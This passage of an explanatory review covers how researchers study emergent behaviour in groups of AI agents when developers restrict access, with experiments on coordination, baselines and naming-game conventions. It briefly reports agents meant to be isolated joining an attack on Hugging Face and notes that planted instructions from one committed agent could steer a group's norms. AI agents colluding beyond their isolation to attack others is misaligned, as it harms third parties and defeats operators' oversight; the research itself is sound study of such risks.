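# How researchers study emergent behaviour among AI agents when outside access is limited

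## Emergent behaviour and what outsiders can see of it

An AI agent is a model, today usually a large language model, set up to pursue a task over many steps. It takes an action, receives the result and chooses its next action based on that result. A language model cannot do this alone. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a model plus a "harness" of ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools for it, keeps track of state and runs the loop. This code is also called a scaffold. Two agents built on the same model can act quite differently if their scaffolds give them different tools, memories or instructions.

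A swarm is a large number of agents that run at the same time and can affect one another. They can do so without talking, through anything that one agent changes and another reads, such as a shared folder or a market price.

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a group of AI agents that arises from their interaction and that nobody designed into any one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes emergence from accumulation. If a thousand agents each send one email, they will fill an inbox, but this isn't emergent behaviour because each agent would have sent its email without the others.

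In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose, using invented figures, that one program always prices 1% below its rival and the other always prices 25% above. Each full round then multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and a $50 book passes $24 million in the sixty-second round. Against a seller with a fixed price, either program would look harmless, since one would give a small discount and the other would charge a steady premium. The prices keep climbing only when the two programs react to each other. Anyone could watch this happen on the public page, but only the sellers could read the rules that drove it. Researchers who study groups of AI agents from outside often have to infer the rules from visible behaviour too, and those rules are far more complicated.

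### Why tests of one agent do not settle how a group behaves

Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, which can miss failures that arise when systems interact. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in a small experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy further on US driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and the other on Indian conventions, under which drivers move left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two specialised models failed to clear a path 31 times (77.5%), while models without the extra training failed twice (5%). The experiment shows that two models can fail badly together even when each correctly follows a workable rule. The researchers created the conflict deliberately and the models are old, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen in practice.

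Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but still cannot fit their actions together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when pricing algorithms at German petrol stations appear to have learned to keep prices high. Because a disposition to cooperate is useful in a team but harmful in a market, researchers cannot tell from one agent's cooperativeness score whether that disposition will help or harm in a given deployment.

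Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors behind these failures, and these factors operate largely regardless of the agents' goals. Some agents know things that others do not (information asymmetries). The way agents are connected can turn a small local change into a large one (network effects). Training and competition favour some traits over others, including unpleasant ones (selection pressures), and agents that keep adapting to each other can fall into feedback loops (destabilising dynamics). Agents may be unable to make promises that others believe, or may commit themselves to carrying out threats (commitment and trust). A collection of harmless parts may acquire abilities or goals that none of them has (emergent agency). A group also gives attackers openings that a single system lacks (multi-agent security).

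Several of these are properties of the links between agents, which a test of one agent leaves out by construction. A system can work as intended locally and still contribute to harm across the network. In another of the report's experiments, GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles again and again in different styles, and after each rewrite the same model answered factual questions about the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of roughly five points a step, which a check on any single rewrite might well let pass. (By the report's own definition this is arguably closer to accumulation than to emergence, and the line is not always easy to draw.)

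Developers do have a practical excuse, since experiments with many copies of an advanced model are expensive and a realistic environment for them is hard to build. The risk also looked remote in early 2025, when Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had shown collective agency. That changed in July 2026, when roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the episode from OpenAI's records.

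### The separate ways in which a system is closed

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, could do that work only because OpenAI let its investigators in. Most researchers have no such invitation, and "closed" can mean several things for them, which come apart in practice:

- The model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, may be secret. Outsiders then cannot run their own copy or look inside it.
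- The developer may hide the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request. Agents that share hidden instructions can act alike without any contact.
- The scaffold may be secret, and with it the agents' tools, their memory and the channels through which they could reach one another.
- A platform may keep its data on who posted, who read what, and when.
- The company may hold back the logs of individual runs, or release them without the model's reasoning text.
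- The model may never have left the company at all, in which case outsiders may not know that there is anything to study.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an investigator may have logs but not the instructions the system was given at the time, or a model's parameters but not its training data. Providers also update models without notice, so even researchers who keep their access may be unable to reproduce last month's experiment.

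*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the fullest account of what developers disclose about agents. They screened 95 candidates and kept 30 widely used products, from ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code to business tools by Salesforce and SAP. For each product, they filled in 45 fields from public documents as of 31 December 2025, and they ran no tests of their own. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

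The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation (56%). Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than just the underlying model. Twenty-three agents were fully closed. The other seven had an open framework or scaffold. They include OpenAI Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, whose underlying models are still closed.

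These figures are counts of missing disclosures. A missing disclosure does not prove that a company skipped the tests, so the Index separates "none found" from confirmed absence. Two of its smaller findings matter more for the study of groups. First, six agents supported a common protocol for communicating with each other, and all six were business platforms, the category with the largest share of empty safety fields (66%). Second, nearly all 30 agents ran on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so many agents on the open internet may behave alike because they share a model. The Index excludes agents that run only inside AI companies, which Staufer and colleagues consider much more opaque still.

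Disclosure about the underlying models is not much better. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, and the average was 40 out of 100. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes this as a significant fall from the year before, though part of the fall may have come from the researchers making several indicators stricter.

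### A ladder of access

What researchers can find out depends on which of these layers they can access. Access is usually described as black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box (some further material) or white-box (the model's internals). Definitions of grey-box access vary. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include logs and instructions, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a limited view of the model's internal workings. Both schemes fit single systems best. For groups of agents, it helps to add the traces they leave in public and the records of the platforms where they interact.

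| Rung | What it reaches | Who usually has it | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public traces | Posts, edits and files that agents leave on open websites | Anyone, including journalists and volunteers | Did something happen, where and when? Do different accounts reuse the same names or phrases? | Which company or model is behind it, and how much activity left no trace |
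| Black-box access | A model's responses to inputs that the researcher chooses | Anyone with an account; invited evaluators before release | How do these models act in a group that the researcher builds? What changes when one condition changes? | Whether the deployed group, with its own scaffold, does the same |
| Platform data | Messages, timings and links among the agents on one platform | The operator; researchers who obtain or collect the data | Who responded to whom, and how far did a pattern spread? | The agents' instructions and reasoning, and any human hand behind an account |
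| Supervised reading of logs | Transcripts of runs, sometimes with raw reasoning, on the company's terms | A few invited investigators | What did the agents know of each other, and what reasons did they write down? | Whatever the company did not select, or redacted |
| Full inside access | Parameters, training data, all logs, and the means to run everything again | The developer's own staff | Which part of the training or set-up produced the behaviour, and does it recur? | How other companies' agents would respond, and whether outsiders can check the account |

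At the lowest level of access, outsiders search the open web. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September 2026, including the wiki of a school chemistry class. They could not link most of the newly found sites to any company. Platform data becomes important where agents gather in one place. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a forum only for AI agents, drew 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. The OpenAI investigation belongs to the fourth level of access. Three people spent six days on the company's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

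A higher level of access does not always include the levels below it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats access to logs, source code and internal documents, which it calls "outside-the-box", as separate from access to the model's internals, and an auditor may have either kind without the other. The length of access also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

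Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical case to show how much an investigator's access affects the conclusion. A financial firm deploys an AI assistant, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has its own logs and instructions, so it can replay parts of the episode and look for a planted document or a malicious prompt, but it cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model. The model's provider can test whether bad training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the assistant's outputs has to imitate the system with a substitute model, and reaches a much less certain conclusion. The problem is worse with a group of agents, because the two agents in a conversation may belong to different companies, each with half of the record.

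Even the highest level of access doesn't settle every question. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported "a lot of uncertainty" about how interaction between agents looks at scale, even though the company can inspect its own models freely.

### Why developers keep systems closed, and what researchers object to

Some of the reasons for limiting outside access are good. Charnock and colleagues argue for wider access but describe the security risks in detail. An evaluator who can retrain a model and probe its safety filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge is dangerous if it leaks. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Supervising outsiders also takes time that staff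 with the right experience may not have.

Companies are reluctant to show reasoning text largely because they want to protect trade secrets. A competitor can train a cheaper model on the raw reasoning of a better one, a practice called distillation. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* presents hiding that text as a commercial defence. As the headline indicates, customers can then no longer see why their own agents went wrong.

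User privacy is a separate issue because the interests at stake are those of users, not the company. Agents read their users' mail, code and customer records, and the logs preserve what they read. Hammond and colleagues, who want more monitoring of agents, accept that it raises serious privacy concerns. The problem is harder when agents interact in a group, because one user may consent to the release of a transcript that also contains messages from the agent of another user who hasn't consented.

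Researchers object more to companies setting the limits alone than to the limits themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that third-party access still depends on the developer's discretion. This can influence what third parties publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, with access to raw reasoning text. The arrangement was unusually open, and METR did not need the companies' approval to publish. But each company could redact non-public information about itself or withdraw without public notice. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*,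 METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

Companies may have little reason to offer this without being asked. The large developers were in the middle of the transparency ranking, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that they try to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. Tests that put several developers' agents together are also commercially sensitive, because each company would have to expose its agents to its rivals.

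Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries can probably handle the security and staffing problems: confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms, and interfaces that let an evaluator analyse a model without taking a copy. That is plausible, though those industries' secrets are harder to copy than a file of parameters, and they concede that some of the technical tools are not yet efficient enough for large-scale work. The security argument is also much stronger against releasing parameters or the details of safety filters than against telling researchers how many agents ran at once, which model they shared and through which channels they could reach one another. A study of group behaviour needs those facts first. The text of the messages is harder to release, but privacy is a better objection to releasing it than security.

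## Telling a group effect from many similar individuals

Agreement alone doesn't show emergent behaviour. Ten agents that choose the same option may have influenced one another, or they may simply be copies of one model. Anthropic has found that copies of its own agents make near-identical choices. A shared model is a common cause, something that makes agents act alike without any contact between them. A shared prompt or a web page that they all read can have the same effect.

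To judge agreement, researchers need a baseline, which is an estimate of how the group would behave if its members did not influence one another. Suppose ten agents choose between A and B, and each picks A with probability 0.9 when working alone. Without any influence, all ten would pick A with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a unanimous group would not be unusual. If each agent picked A with probability 0.5, unanimity would be surprising, because all ten would agree on one option or the other with probability 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

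Agents can agree more often than the baseline predicts without influencing one another. Suppose the developer changes the agents' hidden instructions from day to day, so that each agent picks A with probability 0.95 on half of the days and B with probability 0.95 on the other half. Over a month every agent picks A half the time, so the simple baseline again predicts agreement in 0.2% of runs. But ten agents with no contact would all agree in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). An outsider who cannot see the instructions would find about 300 times the expected agreement, although no agent had affected any other. A good baseline has to come from agents working under the same conditions at the same time.

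### Breaking the links between agents

The most direct remedy is to run the same agents in isolation. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, did this with groups of eight copies of an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. Each copy received a private brief about how to divide a budget. The copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds in some groups and did not talk in others. Before and after, every copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. In two separate scenarios, the changes added up across the questionnaire's five traits averaged 1.68 and 1.63 points for the talking copies, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 for the silent ones.

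This apparently strong social effect may have come partly from writing, because the silent copies had also written nothing for 30 rounds. Isolated agents are a fair baseline only if they do as much work as the agents in the group, so the researchers added a condition in which each copy wrote alone, with the same number of calls to the model as in the talking groups. The answers of these solitary copies shifted by 1.45 and 1.43 points. Writing alone reproduced about three quarters of the apparent social effect, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant in either scenario. With eight talking groups and five solitary ones per scenario, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so whether talking itself shifts the answers is still an open question. Talking did lead copies in the same group to describe their budget views in similar words, which solitary copies did not do.

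Agents that have talked to each other share a history, so their answers are not independent observations. Zheng and colleagues treat each interacting group as one sample, however many agents it contains. By that rule, a platform where a million agents are all in contact counts as one sample.

Researchers who already have many groups can shuffle them, assembling artificial groups from agents that worked under the same conditions but never met. Shuffling preserves agreement that comes from the shared model and removes agreement that comes from contact. If real groups are unanimous in 60% of cases and shuffled groups in 35%, the extra 25 points come from contact or from something else specific to each group, such as a document that only its members saw. In a related approach, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether communication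 patterns between pairs recur across repeated worlds of 50 agents more often than a calculated chance baseline predicts.

If agents coordinate through messages, cutting the channel between them should weaken the pattern, and researchers who control the channel can test this. But deleting a message also shortens the receiving agent's prompt, which may change its behaviour regardless of what the message said. The experiments in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) address this by giving an agent the same decision under four conditions: with the partner's real message, with dummy text in the same format, with the agent's own words presented as the partner's, and with no message. If dummy text has the same effect as the real message, the content made no difference. Researchers can also delay messages, which is gentler than cutting them. If every message arrives ten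 minutes late and the receiver's change of behaviour also comes ten minutes late, the message probably caused it, since a common cause would have changed the behaviour at the original time.

Replaying a run with one thing changed gives the finest control. For *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), researchers had agents play 30 social-deduction games, in which players talk and vote to find hidden opponents. They saved each game at the start of every in-game day, then replayed the day with one speaker's wording rewritten. The underlying model can answer the same prompt differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so they also replayed days unchanged for comparison, to avoid mistaking ordinary noise for the effect of a polite phrase. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the same idea to failures by redrawing one step of a run and measuring how far the distribution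 of outcomes shifts.

### Information that only the group carries

A different approach looks for a pattern that identical copies cannot produce just by agreeing. It uses information theory to measure, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Synergy is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) gives the exclusive-or rule as an example. Applied to two fair coin tosses, the rule gives an outcome of 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only one coin still has even odds on the outcome, so each coin alone provides 0 bits of information about it. Both coins together determine the outcome and provide 1 bit. Redundancy is the opposite case, in which sources provide the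 same information. If two agents both report the outcome correctly, each report provides 1 bit, and so do the two together.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to split the total into such parts. For two sources:

total information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

Researchers can measure how much information two sources give about an outcome, both separately and together. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so they also have to choose a definition of one part, commonly redundancy, and their choice affects the result. Suppose the outcome is 1 only when two coins both show heads. Together the coins give 0.81 bits of information about the outcome, and each alone gives 0.31. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits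 of synergy. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) get 0.31 bits of synergy for the same case, because they count only what an observer could learn about the outcome without learning anything about either coin. Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy also has critics, and *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposes a replacement.

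Synergy seems to offer a way around the problem of common causes, because copies that act in perfect step supply only redundant information. Riedl and Rosas go further and propose calling a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters. That criterion seems too narrow. When every agent copies the first mover, the herd clearly arises from interaction, but each agent's action gives an observer the same information. Synergy shows that an observer has to look at the parts together, but it doesn't prove that the parts influence each other, since the two coins carry a full bit of synergy and neither affects the other.

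### Riedl's guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten agents built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents exchange no messages, cannot see each other's guesses and do not know the group's size. They all receive the same feedback on whether the total was too high or too low.

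Agents that all behave the same way fail at this game. If the target is 134 and all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all move to 14, the total is 140, which is too high, and they can swing between the two for ever. They could win if, for example, four agents settled on 14 and six stayed at 13, so agents that began alike have to start behaving differently.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The plain version included the rules and advice to search by halving the range. The persona version also gave each agent an invented character. The third version added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement those guesses.

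For each pair of agents, Riedl tested whether their current guesses together predicted their next two guesses in a way that neither did alone. Riedl also tested whether the group's total error predicted its own next value better than the individual guesses did when their separate predictive power was added up. Short records make such estimates too high, so Riedl reduced each guess to "high" or "low" and compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. Another shifted the agents' records in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks the coordination between them.

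On the pair test, about 32% of groups showed significant synergy, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The rate was 37% for the plain version, 44% with personas and 18% with the added instruction. The evidence from the group-error test was weaker, as only about 3.5% of groups passed it individually, which is no more than chance would produce. Pooling all 600 groups did give a highly significant result, but this is weak evidence about any particular group.

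The added instruction to consider other agents made a clearer difference to alignment. Riedl measured how well the guesses of any three agents together predicted the group's next error. The result was close to zero with the plain and persona versions and clearly positive with the instruction. Agents with personas also kept more stable individual habits, and the instruction strengthened those habits further. Yet the success rate did not differ significantly between the three versions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs a common aim as well as a division of labour.

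The synergy finding depends on how the data are corrected. In a stricter analysis, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels and subtracted what simulated agents would do if each searched mechanically without coordinating. Only the groups told to consider others then passed the pair test, with a p-value of 0.025 (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no synergy). The plain and persona groups had p-values of 0.90 and above. When Riedl kept the three levels but removed only a steady trend over time, the plain and persona groups passed and the groups told to consider others failed, with a p-value of 0.99. Riedl considers the subtraction of mechanical searchers the better test and attributes the reversal to sparse data. That is reasonable, but both corrections are defensible, so the finding needs confirmation from another task, since this study used only one.

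Riedl also ran 100 groups per version on each of four other models. Groups using the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved the game in at most 14% of runs. Groups using the other models solved it in 51% to 75% of runs and showed signs of synergy on most but not all tests. Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning when the feedback contradicted their own search, so Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

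Two further limits matter for studying swarms. First, the agents affect one another only through the shared feedback, which is also a common cause that moves them all at once. A sharper test would give each agent feedback recorded from a different group, so that it still had something to react to but could not influence its neighbours. Second, large groups are hard to analyse, because the number of terms in a full decomposition grows so fast that Riedl and Rosas call it intractable for six or more sources. Riedl therefore worked with groups of two and three, which can miss patterns that involve more agents. The roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would form about 245,000 pairs.

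### Who can run these tests

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that causal methods must become central to this research. They start from an old dispute in psychology over whether character or situation explains what people do. A language-model agent has dispositions from its training, and the group is its situation. Interacting with the group changes how the agent behaves without changing the model's parameters. Neither the dispositions nor the situation explains the result alone. In the naming game, for example, groups developed shared biases that their members did not have individually. Researchers therefore need methods that trace a pattern to particular agents, traits or exchanges, and that predict how a new rule would affect the whole group.

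Standard causal methods have trouble with interference, which occurs when treating one subject affects another. A drug trial assumes that one patient's pill does not change another patient's health. But if a researcher gives a new safety rule to half of the agents in a group, the other half will react to the changed behaviour around them, so comparing the halves no longer isolates the rule's effect. Ferrarotti and colleagues think that being able to rerun AI agents partly compensates for this. An experimenter can roughly repeat a recorded exchange between agents with one part removed, which is impossible with a real bank run. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, also want researchers to test hypotheses by intervening as well as observing.

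That advantage belongs mainly to whoever controls the agents:

| Method | What the researcher needs | What logs alone allow |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated runs | The same model, prompts and workload, without contact | Nothing direct; a rebuilt version may come close |
| Shuffling members | Control of who joins which group | Artificial groups made from the records of agents that never met |
| Cutting or delaying messages | Control of the channel | A comparison only if an outage or rule change happened to do it |
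| Replay with one change | The model version and everything the agent had in its prompt and memory at that moment | A list of the moments worth replaying |
| Information decomposition | Many well-timed records of what each agent did | The full calculation, but no proof of influence |

Researchers can do more with logs than count agreements. Ferrarotti and colleagues suggest measures such as transfer entropy, which captures how much one agent's past improves a prediction of another agent's next step, beyond what the second agent's own past provides. But if a web page changes and one agent checks it on the hour and another five minutes later, the first agent's behaviour will predict the second's even though they have never been in contact. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy found through observation alone does not justify a causal claim, and advise researchers to randomise factors such as the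 agents' roles or prompts.

Ferrarotti and colleagues are therefore right about claims of influence, but most outsiders cannot meet that standard on a closed system. They can run proper experiments on groups they build themselves, but must then show that the closed system works the same way. With logs, they can rule out chance and sometimes a particular common cause. If one agent generates a long random code and another later repeats it, the fact that they share a model is a poor explanation for the match, and researchers still have to find out how the code got from one to the other.

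### Whether "emergent" only means "not yet explained"

A sceptic may suspect that researchers call a pattern emergent when they don't yet know its cause, and some definitions allow this. *Varieties of Emergence* defines a phenomenon as weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. On that definition, a closed system could seem more emergent than an open one because outsiders know less about it. If every agent had a hidden instruction to choose A, their consensus would count as emergent until outsiders learned of the instruction.

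Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines emergence without reference to what anyone expects. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino grows wildly, throws off moving shapes and settles down after 1,103 steps. Although the rules are fully known, the only way to find out whether the pattern settles, as far as anyone knows, is to run it. Bedau holds that an ideal calculator with complete knowledge would be faster but would still have to simulate.

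This is a good answer to the objection that emergence is just missing information about the parts, but a weaker one to the worry that someone may yet find a shortcut. Bedau admits that there is generally no proof that a shortcut is impossible, and relies on the fact that nobody has found one. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* also discusses Wilson's 2013 objection that a definition based on what can be derived is still about knowledge rather than the world. Groups of language models are in much the same position as the R pentomino, since no one has proved that a shortcut is impossible.

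Bedau's definition also sorts some cases in ways that may seem odd. The Amazon price spiral arose entirely from two programs interacting, but it isn't weakly emergent in his sense because one line of arithmetic gives the price after 62 rounds. He accepts that weak emergence is common and often uninteresting. His account is useful for studying closed systems because it separates a lack of access from the need to simulate. Outsiders may fail to predict a group's behaviour because a company hides its prompts and scaffold, but the company's own engineers, who can read both, may still have to run the agents together to find out what they will do.

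## Controlled experiments through public model interfaces

Outsiders can also study how agents behave together by building a group themselves. An account with the model's provider is usually enough. The researcher writes a program that sends text to the model through its public interface (an API) and reads the replies. Because the model keeps no memory between requests, the program keeps a separate record for each agent and includes it in that agent's next prompt. A single model can therefore supply every agent in a group of 24.

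The model is the only closed part of these experiments. The researcher decides which agents meet, what each one remembers and what earns it points. An agent learns about the others only from text that the researcher's program puts in its prompt, so the researcher knows every channel through which one agent can affect another. In a deployed system, outsiders would first have to find those channels. The drawback is that the agents are very simple. Most of those described below have no tools and choose between a few words, so they only loosely qualify as agents.

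### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a community comes to share a word when nobody is in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, played it with groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model. One turn goes like this:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of allowed names in random order, and a record of its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points.
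3. Each agent picks a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both records and picks the next pair.

Agents earn points only for matching one partner. The prompt describes a two-player game and does not mention a group, so no agent has a reason to aim for a general agreement. The researchers also checked that the models understood the game by asking them about the rules, the history and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, though Llama 2, the oldest model, was poor at counting its own past choices.

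Groups of 24 agents, choosing from ten letters, still came to agree on one. Groups built on three of the four models did so within 15 rounds of play across the whole population, while those built on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, at about the same speed.

Ashery and colleagues traced how a preference emerged in the early encounters between Llama 3.1 agents that could choose only two letters, Q and M. In the first encounter, when agents had no history, they chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is too close to half to count as a preference. In the second, agents that had matched their partner repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and agents that had failed switched 97.3% of the time. This sensible rule still favoured neither letter significantly. A clear preference appeared in the third encounter, when the share of M rose to 56.3%. Part of the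 rise came from agents that had failed twice. Those that had played M and then Q returned to M in 85% of cases, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%. The preference then grew because agents that met M more often also matched on M more often, and kept playing it.

The researchers then tested how firmly a convention holds. They started with groups in full agreement on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. The last two columns of the table give the smallest minority that converted everyone else. "Favoured" means the letter that groups of that model settled on more often, which was M for all four models.

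| Model | Single agents choosing the favoured letter, with no history | Groups settling on it, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn the favoured letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
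| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The Llama 3 results are the best evidence against the possibility that groups merely magnify a preference too small for the test to detect in single agents. This could happen in principle, because a slight individual preference is enough to decide the outcome in the mathematical version of the game. But single Llama 3 agents chose the favoured letter slightly less than half the time, and all 40 groups still settled on it. The evidence for Claude is much weaker. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, and five committed agents could overturn either letter, which also suggests that Claude groups had little bias.

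"Absent in single agents" also has a narrow meaning here, since it refers to agents with an empty memory. The asymmetry that drives the group's behaviour lies in how one agent responds to particular histories. Ashery and colleagues found it by giving those histories to single agents, so a single-agent test could catch the bias if the tester knew which histories to try. In the group, the agents' interactions produce those histories.

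The bias does not seem to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training developed a bias even sooner, in the second encounter. The bias also appeared with random strings in place of letters and with two other wordings of the prompt, but its strength depended on the labels. All 40 Llama 3 groups preferred X to Y and Alice to Bob, but they split 24 to 16 between F and J.

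Earlier experiments with people, in a similar game, found that a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a group's convention. For these models, the share needed ranged from zero to two thirds. Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. The comparison between models is rough, since the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five and the researchers ran that test only three times. Still, one committed agent in a group of 48 changed the whole group's convention, which is worrying for anyone whose agents take messages from strangers. Ashery and colleagues point out that an attacker could use planted instructions to steer a group's norms in this way.

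### Why one group size is not enough

Most studies of this kind compare a single agent with a group of fixed size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's press release for City St George's, University of London.

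The researchers simulated a million agents instead of running them live. With two words to choose from and a memory of up to five encounters, each with four possible outcomes, an agent can have only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers obtained each model's probability of choosing each word and stored it in a table. The simulated agents used this table instead of calling the model, and they behaved very similarly to live groups.

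This method is an elegant way to study a closed model because, for this one task, the table contains everything that matters about the model. But it works best when the interface returns the probabilities of possible next words, which providers have some reason to withhold. Three of the four models were open-weight, so the researchers could run them on their own hardware. They accessed GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

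In groups of 24, interaction distorted individual preferences in three ways. Some groups amplified a preference their members already had, some developed a preference although their members were neutral, and some settled on the word their members had disfavoured. The mathematical naming game, whose agents have fixed preferences, produces only amplification. The word a group settled on also depended on the model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", Phi and Qwen groups settled on "her" and GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started out nearly neutral.

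Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in every run. A few chance matches early on can lead a small group to settle on either word. In a large group these chance effects average out, and a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their histories decides the result.

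The outcome became certain with just two Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", but it took around 10,000 Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White". Group size could also change the kind of distortion. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more reversed this preference. A safety test with four agents would have missed the reversal, and a test with 24 Qwen agents would have given mixed results for a word pair on which a very large group always makes the same choice. Baronchelli, the senior author, concludes in Quadir's release that researchers "have to sweep the range". That seems right, and it is another reason for companies to disclose how many agents were running.

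For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

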